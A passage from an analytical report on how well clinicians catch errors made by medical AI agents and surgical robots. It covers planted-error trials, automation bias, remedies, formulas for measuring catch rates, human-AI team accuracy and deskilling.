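| Carrying linen or routine supplies in a hospital | Mapped routes, low speed and obstacle sensors | The item arrives late | Usually on delivery |
| Moving parts inside a fenced industrial cell | A fence and a gate switch that stops the robot | Production pauses | When a machine or worker measures the part |
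| Cutting the duct of a gallbladder | Limits that depend on recognising the anatomy | A surgeon must finish the operation | During surgery or days later |

Fenced industrial work meets the conditions best. If the robot's model fails completely, the robot may ruin a batch of parts, but it cannot hit a worker outside the fence. Opening the gate triggers a stop that does not depend on the model. The factory can also measure every part automatically instead of relying on a small sample. A robot doing the same job among people without a fence would need a separate safety case, even if its error rate were the same.

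Hospital delivery is a little harder, because the robot shares corridors with patients. It can move slowly, stop when something blocks its way and call a person if it remains stuck. A robot that makes 100 trips a day completes 3,000 in a month, so a hospital can gather evidence quickly. But that evidence applies mainly to its own corridors, and a hospital with steeper ramps or busier lifts would have to test again. Late linen is a nuisance, but urgent deliveries, such as blood for a patient who is bleeding, need a person to follow them or a guaranteed backup because a delay could be fatal.

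Within surgery, harvesting hair follicles comes closest to a task that needs no professional in each case. The robot repeats a small action many times in one session, each result is visible, and a single error usually loses one graft. But the patient may move or bleed, so somebody still has to stay nearby. Cutting a gallbladder duct has almost none of these advantages. SRT-H's eight successes on removed pig gallbladders are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31% by the same calculation, which is far too high to let a robot make that cut with no surgeon watching.

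## Whether professionals catch an agent's errors

Approval and supervision protect patients only if the reviewer notices the agent's mistakes. There is a strong reason to keep professionals involved in each case if they catch most errors, but if they miss most of them, a hospital that stops reviewing a bounded task loses less protection than it appears to.

To measure the catch rate, somebody has to know which outputs are wrong. Researchers usually make sure of this by planting the errors themselves.

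### Experiments with planted errors

The experiment closest to an approval gate is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. On average, each physician missed two thirds of these, and only one physician addressed all four. 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy. The study is small, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, so the result is not due to one unusually difficult draft.

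*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for accuracy of the top diagnosis.

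These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because the other three recommendations were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. These physicians were misled despite their training, and whether the training helped at all is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

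*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), that found an even larger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

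Pharmacists did much better in a trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo of the right drug. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When an AI told them to approve a wrongly filled bottle, they still rejected it 76.7% or 83.3% of the time, depending on how the advice was displayed. False alarms had a clearer effect. Pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles without AI, but only 81.2% when the AI gave plain advice to reject them.

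Two trials with specialists are also more encouraging, though neither reliably measures how often specialists catch the AI's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists who worked with AMIE identified its hallucinations most of the time, but the cardiologists themselves reported how often hallucinations occurred, so that figure leaves out any they overlooked. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's, but they had few opportunities to do so. Unassisted clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37% of cases, and the AI was wrong in 23%. If the AI's errors were independent of the clinicians', a clinician who always deferred to the AI would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one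 in only about 9% of cases.

People also miss errors in other people's work, so automation bias doesn't explain every missed error. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites research in which peer reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors planted in reports of medical trials, the same one-third catch rate as in Biro's experiment. Reviewing a finished text is hard whoever wrote it, so a better-informed attitude to AI would probably solve only part of the problem.

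### People who supervise agents and robots

Most of these trials tested advice, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that did the work itself. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills asked a coding agent to write short functions and then checked the results. Some functions contained defects that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

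Participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of checking doesn't explain their failures. In 23 of the 65, the check was too general to be of much use, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but misread it in five of them.

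Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A hospital therefore can't establish that reviews work by asking physicians how sure they are or by counting how often they open the chart. Not all the participants were professional programmers, and beginners fixed 17% of the defects while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

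For robots, there does not seem to be a comparable trial with professionals. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in a bin, but it measured how reliable they thought the robot was. In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people reacted less strongly as a robot kept putting clothes in the wrong basket. These errors were easy to see, but the hardest error for a surgeon to catch would be a smooth movement towards the wrong duct.

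A simulator could safely test whether surgeons catch errors in a robot's plan. They would approve or reject a series of proposed cutting lines, a few of which would cross the wrong structure. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence from scans and prescriptions is the best available guide to how surgeons would review a plan. It is less useful for predicting how they would supervise a moving arm, because they may recognise an error but not have time to stop it.

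### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. Researchers measure the pull as

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, then w is 0.5.

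Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Giving the AI that much weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either, and the experts did improve overall. But inaccurate advice also led experts to abandon correct estimates, at a rate of about 7%. The physician who reviews a potassium order is in a similar position, because a proposed dose of 40 mEq becomes the starting point for judging the right dose.

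Falling vigilance can cause professionals to miss errors, but vigilance does not always fall after Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected. The experts found cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 mammograms without a 20-minute break, and most of them took over two hours to read that many. They also read faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests as each session went on.

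So experts who set their own pace can stay alert for rare findings much longer than laboratory studies imply. But these experts were looking for disease themselves, whereas an approver checks the work of a machine that has nearly always been right. The coding experiment suggests that this difference matters. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers would have plenty of time to become less suspicious of an agent that is right 99 times in a row.

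Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the time for half of the images. Under the limit, wrong AI advice did not overturn the experts' correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. Reviewers may also speed up without being told to. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) fell by 7%.

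Fluent explanations and apparent evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

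The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so those 23 errors may simply have been subtler. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the advice to show evidence beside every proposal. A linked guideline leaves room for interpretation, unlike a linked lab result, and a tired reader may accept a passage that is on the right topic but does not support the proposed dose.

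The last cause is a lack of independent information, as when a physician reads only the agent's summary. The pharmacists in Lester's study had a reference photograph on the screen, and wrong advice to approve a bottle barely affected them. The photograph probably explains this, but the tasks are too different to prove it.

Expertise can also help professionals catch an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the AI. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were much less resistant to AI errors, so a hospital should not assume that experience is enough protection.

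### Which remedies work

There is only weak evidence that asking reviewers to record their own judgment first reduces anchoring. Physicians in Chanda's study did this and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. According to the nephrology paper, accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The order therefore made little difference to overall accuracy, though it might still affect how many errors people catch.

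A stricter version keeps the two judgments separate until both are final. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's conclusions. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's added 82. The second reader also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. To check a medication agent this way, a physician would choose a dose before seeing the agent's, and software would flag any difference. This would probably catch many errors, but the agent would save little time because the physician would still have to do the whole task. It makes sense for the most dangerous drugs and for a random sample of other orders.

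There is better evidence for showing professionals how uncertain an agent's answers are. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to the Qazi trial, 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three language models of different families, so part of the benefit may come from independent information rather than the display. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm.

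Lester and colleagues report that displaying the AI's uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a bottle, because they rejected 83.3% of such bottles with the display and 76.7% without it. But each group had 15 pharmacists who saw only two of these bottles each, so the difference is 25 rejections of 30 against 23. The display more clearly led pharmacists to reject good bottles. When the AI was right to approve a bottle, pharmacists who saw its uncertainty accepted 94.1%, compared with 99.2% for those who saw plain advice, or about 59 needless rejections per 1,000 good bottles instead of 8. A pharmacy might accept these extra rejections, since checking a bottle again does less harm than giving someone the wrong drug.

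Explanations have not proved a dependable safeguard. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that one kind helped. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some had no help, while GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 points above the group without AI, and the researchers conclude that such reasoning helps physicians spot errors.

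Their figures for wrong advice barely support this conclusion. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% with the bare answer. With the ranked list, they gave the AI's first choice 63–80% of the time, although physicians use such lists partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The step-by-step version was also right slightly more often (80% against 75%). This explains some of its advantage, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the difference.

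According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reached a similar conclusion about written reasoning. When a model's answer is wrong, its explanation often contains the same mistake.

Planting test errors might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many errors they catch. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. In the coding experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may account for some of the increase. No trial seems to have tested whether regularly planting errors keeps clinicians alert when they review an agent's work.

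Short compulsory shifts look less useful than their popularity suggests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and chose their own breaks detected as many planted threats as those limited to 20 minutes. In their own data, mammography experts raised more false alarms after each break. In an earlier trial, the two readers of each mammogram went through the cases in opposite orders so that their attention would not flag on the same women, but this had no effect in short sessions. These findings don't count against the EDPS's suggestion of a maximum workload, which limits the number of cases rather than the time between breaks, but they do mean that such a limit is currently based more on common sense than on trials.

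All of these remedies depend on professionals having enough time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which found that editing an AI's reply may take longer than writing one. If carefully reviewing an agent's work takes longer than doing the task, the hospital would do better without the agent.

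### How a hospital could measure its own catch rate

The number of errors a hospital needs follows from the usual formula for estimating a percentage:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

Here c is the catch rate and d is the margin of error. A catch rate of 50% requires the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. If 5% of cases contain an error, the hospital has to examine about 1,900 cases to find that many.

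Errors may well be rarer than that. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found hallucinations in 3.4% of 1,469 outputs, which would mean about 2,800 cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, which would mean about 4,200. The choice of denominator also matters. In the same paper, a wrong AI prediction did clear harm in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those where the AI was wrong.

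The hospital also needs an independent expert to examine the cases that the reviewers accepted, since those contain the missed errors. At 12 minutes each, 1,900 cases take 380 hours. The expert will miss some errors too, so the hospital will overestimate the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose there are 100 errors, the reviewers correct 40, and the expert finds half of the other 60. The hospital then knows of 70 errors and calculates a catch rate of 57% instead of 40%.

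The formula also assumes that each error is an independent test, but some reviewers are much better than others, so results from the same reviewer are correlated. If each reviewer faces m errors and this correlation is r, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 12 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the hospital needs about 200 errors and 17 reviewers.

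If the hospital plants errors, it avoids most of the searching because it knows where they are. It could put 96 errors into 480 cases, but reviewers would soon notice that one proposal in five was wrong. The published trials have the same weakness, with errors in about a fifth to a half of the outputs. Their participants may therefore have been more suspicious than they would be at work. They may also have been less careful because no real patient was at risk, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

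A slower test during ordinary work would be more realistic. If ten physicians each reviewed 100 proposals a day, the hospital could plant an error in one of every 200 proposals and have its 96 planted errors in about four weeks. These should copy mistakes the agent has made, including omissions, which are easy to leave out of a test because there is nothing on the screen to alter.

When a hospital tests reviewers with planted orders, the software must prevent those orders from reaching the pharmacy whatever the reviewer does, and must show the correct order immediately afterwards so that the patient's treatment isn't delayed. The false information must also stay out of the real chart. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. If the hospital punishes reviewers for missed errors, they will start rejecting good proposals, so it has to track the false override rate (the share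 of the agent's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones) as well as missed errors.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Developers often cite how rarely professionals change an agent's output. This override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. Three hospitals with 1,000 proposals each could all report an override rate of 1%:

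| | Errors by the agent | Errors caught | Correct proposals spoiled | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker agent, inattentive reviewers | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Weaker agent, reviewers who change the wrong cases | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

A high override rate does not show that professionals are catching an agent's errors either. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts examined 1,000 pieces of AI advice that had warned clinicians of a possible problem. They rated only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, and another 40 as neutral. The clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 cases (23%), and in at least 150 of these the experts considered it safe and appropriate.

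### The result that would settle the question

A decisive study would take place in ordinary work, with errors about as rare as the agent's real ones, and last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Six months is a reasonable minimum. It would randomly assign reviewers to different designs, such as simply approving the agent's output, seeing how uncertain the agent is, or making their own judgment before seeing the agent's. For each design, it would report what share of dangerous errors reviewers caught, how often they overrode the agent when it was right, and how many minutes they spent per case. For surgical robots, surgeons would review the robot's plans in a simulator under the same conditions.

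If reviewers still caught nine out of ten dangerous errors in the sixth month, and the hospital could spare the time this took, the case for approval and supervision would be very strong. If they caught only a third, as in Biro's experiment, routine approval would be hard to defend for low-risk tasks such as booking a repeat blood test. For warfarin doses or surgical cuts, the same result would not justify removing the reviewer. The hospital would then have to pay for an independent judgment in each case, or keep the agent away from those decisions until it made so few errors that it needed no reviewer.

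## Whether professional and agent together do better than either alone

Catching an agent's errors is not enough to make review worthwhile, because reviewers also spoil some of the agent's correct work.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose an agent has accuracy a, and its reviewers have a catch rate c and a false override rate f. The agent gets a share 1 − a of cases wrong, and the reviewers fix a fraction c of these. It gets a share a right, and the reviewers spoil a fraction f of these. Accuracy after review is therefore

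a + (1 − a)c − af

and review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

If an agent gets 95% of its orders right and physicians catch 40% of its errors, they fix 20 of the 50 wrong orders in every 1,000. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 950 correct orders, they add 28 or 29 errors, and accuracy falls to 94.2%. If they wrongly change only 1%, they add nine or ten, and accuracy rises to 96.1%. Physicians improve on the agent's accuracy only if they wrongly change less than about 2.1% of its correct orders.

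The more accurate an agent is, the less of its correct work reviewers can spoil before they do more harm than good. If reviewers catch the same share of errors in both cases, the limit is 4.4% of correct work for an agent that is right 90% of the time and 0.4% for one that is right 99% of the time.

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a tenfold overdose is far worse than a needless blood test. To allow for this, let h₁ be the average harm of the errors that reviewers fix and h₂ the average harm of those they add. Review then helps if

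(1 − a)c·h₁ > af·h₂

Suppose the 20 errors that the physicians fix are overdoses, each causing 10 units of harm, and the 28.5 they add are needless tests, each causing 1. Review then prevents 200 units of harm and causes 28.5, even though accuracy falls to 94.2%. If the harms were reversed, review at the lower false override rate would prevent 20 units and cause 95, even though accuracy would rise to 96.1%. A hospital therefore needs to measure c and f separately for dangerous errors.

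### Breast screening in Sweden

In the largest trial with real patients, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

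Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so false alarms were no more frequent with AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, which it did.

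Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Sensitivity would have reached about 78% even if the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings had not changed. Finding more cancers is valuable if it means finding dangerous ones earlier, but some cancers would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

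The study also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it can't show whether a radiologist is still necessary. The result is strong evidence that radiologists do better with this AI than without it, and that a second radiologist is often unnecessary.

### Primary care in Kenya

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinician's work. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see patients and type notes, and a tool called AI Consult checks the notes and warns of possible mistakes. The formula still applies with the roles swapped. Here a is the clinician's accuracy, c is the share of errors that the clinician corrects because of a warning, and f is the share of correct decisions that the clinician abandons because of one.

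*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI tool that gave them feedback. The clinics' earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, was a partner in the research.

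*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomized trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but not significantly, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

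The AI did improve what clinicians wrote. Experts read 2,000 of the notes, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

The trial found better notes but not measurably better outcomes, which is a reason for caution about the earlier study, because it counted errors and not recoveries. The trial doesn't show that the tool is useless, since treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 serious warnings that experts examined, and the experts thought 716 of the 1,000 responses were unjustified. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but a better model would not by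 itself make clinicians follow good advice.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited the tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri might not have noticed the sound without the tool, which could not have listened to the heart itself.

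### Physicians, language models and the two together

Studies that compare professionals alone, agents alone and the two together mostly use written cases, known as vignettes. Some recent vignette studies still don't test the two together. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (September 2026) used primary care cases to compare physicians with a product called Doctorina. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. The study did not measure how well the physicians would have done with Doctorina's advice.

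These five studies do include the pair, with the newest first:

| Study | Task | Professionals alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, August 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on skin disease | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Intensive-care explanations, August 2026 | Share of texts rated 4 or higher for medical validity | 64.6% | 53.3% | 85.4% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, March 2026 | Average score on five cases | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
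| Everett and colleagues, June 2025 | Diagnosis | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In the four studies of clinical decisions, the AI alone scored highest, professionals working with the AI came second, and professionals alone scored lowest. The difference between the first two was small and not statistically significant in two of the studies. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* had only five cases, and Everett and colleagues could not distinguish the accuracy of professionals working with the AI from that of the AI alone.

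Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to fill in the formula. The AI was right in 644 of 736 answers, so a is 87.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so c is 34%. They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so f is 10.4%. Physicians and AI together therefore got 644 + 31 − 67 = 608 answers right, or 82.6%.

The AI helped these physicians a great deal, but they would have done even better by copying all its answers. In 61 of the 67 cases, they started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one. Too little trust in the AI led to more wrong answers here than too much trust did, although automation bias gets more attention.

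The exception in the table is a writing task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians edited AI drafts that explained end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals rated the edited drafts above the work of either the physicians or the AI alone. A physician can keep the good parts of a draft and change the rest, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no decision.

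*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised diagnosis scores by only 2 percentage points in Goh and colleagues' study of 50 physicians, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. In a companion trial on treatment decisions, 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case.

Less experienced professionals often gain the most from AI support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, support from a language model raised the accuracy of non-specialists' stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85%, while experts did not improve significantly. But in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians improved from 59% to 83% after reading Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions, almost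 as large a gain as their juniors made. These physicians saw the same 40 cases twice, so some of the gain may have come from reviewing the cases again.

How the agent presents its answer also matters. Apart from step-by-step reasoning, the formats that Spitzer and colleagues tested with radiologists added little. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the ranked list added 2.5, and either gain could be due to chance.

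### What the older experiments found

The same pattern appeared before most of these models existed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare very different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

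People and AI working together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

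Since then, AI has come to outperform physicians on many written medical cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues would predict that adding a person in such cases lowers accuracy. There are now also trials with real patients, with less one-sided results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, but that finding may need revising, because traffic-light ratings helped physicians in the 2026 follow-up to the Qazi trial.

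The medical evidence is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be used to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, which was a 59% improvement with a confidence interval so wide that it includes almost any effect, good or bad.

### Why written cases can mislead

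Vignettes favour the AI working alone because they contain only facts that someone has already judged relevant. The physician cannot use bedside cues or ask follow-up questions, and the AI receives a tidy summary that real patients do not provide.

Vignettes can also make a physician and agent together look better than they would be in a clinic, because physicians in a study have time to read the advice and no patients waiting. In Kenya, clinicians had a median of 11 minutes per visit.

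*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for the pair but usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health. The vignette studies compare the professional alone, the agent alone and the two together on artificial cases, while the Swedish and Kenyan trials compare two of these arrangements on real patients. There does not seem to be a large trial that compares all three on real patients. For surgical robots, no study compares all three even on artificial cases.

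### Whether professionals lose skill

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to routine review of a machine's work as well as to taking over from it, because people need some ability to do a task themselves to notice when the machine has done it badly.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, but switched it off on randomly chosen days. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

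The before-and-after design allows other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so patients and working conditions may both have changed. The fall in detection rates remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but it was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall by themselves.

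On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. This also suggests a change in patients or workload, since lost skill on days without AI would not by itself explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it weakens the skills of doctors in the comparison group.

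The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination stayed almost the same. Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so a lapse in attention seems more likely. In letters to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have redirected their effort to other parts of the examination, which is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed to work without AI. The Polish team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

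Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures show how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
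|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

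Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but less so one that uses an agent every day, because its reviewers have to catch errors while the agent is in use. In one experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on.

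### How falling skill changes the formula

If an AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor finds it only by searching independently. A doctor who searches less carefully therefore has a lower catch rate c, even if the AI stays the same.

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time and reviewers spoil 1% of its correct work. Review then raises accuracy only if c, the share of the agent's errors that reviewers correct, is above 19%. If c starts at 40% and loses a fifth of its value every year, it reaches 16% after four years, and accuracy after review falls from 96.1% to 94.9%, slightly below the agent alone. The example is hypothetical; nobody has measured such a decline.

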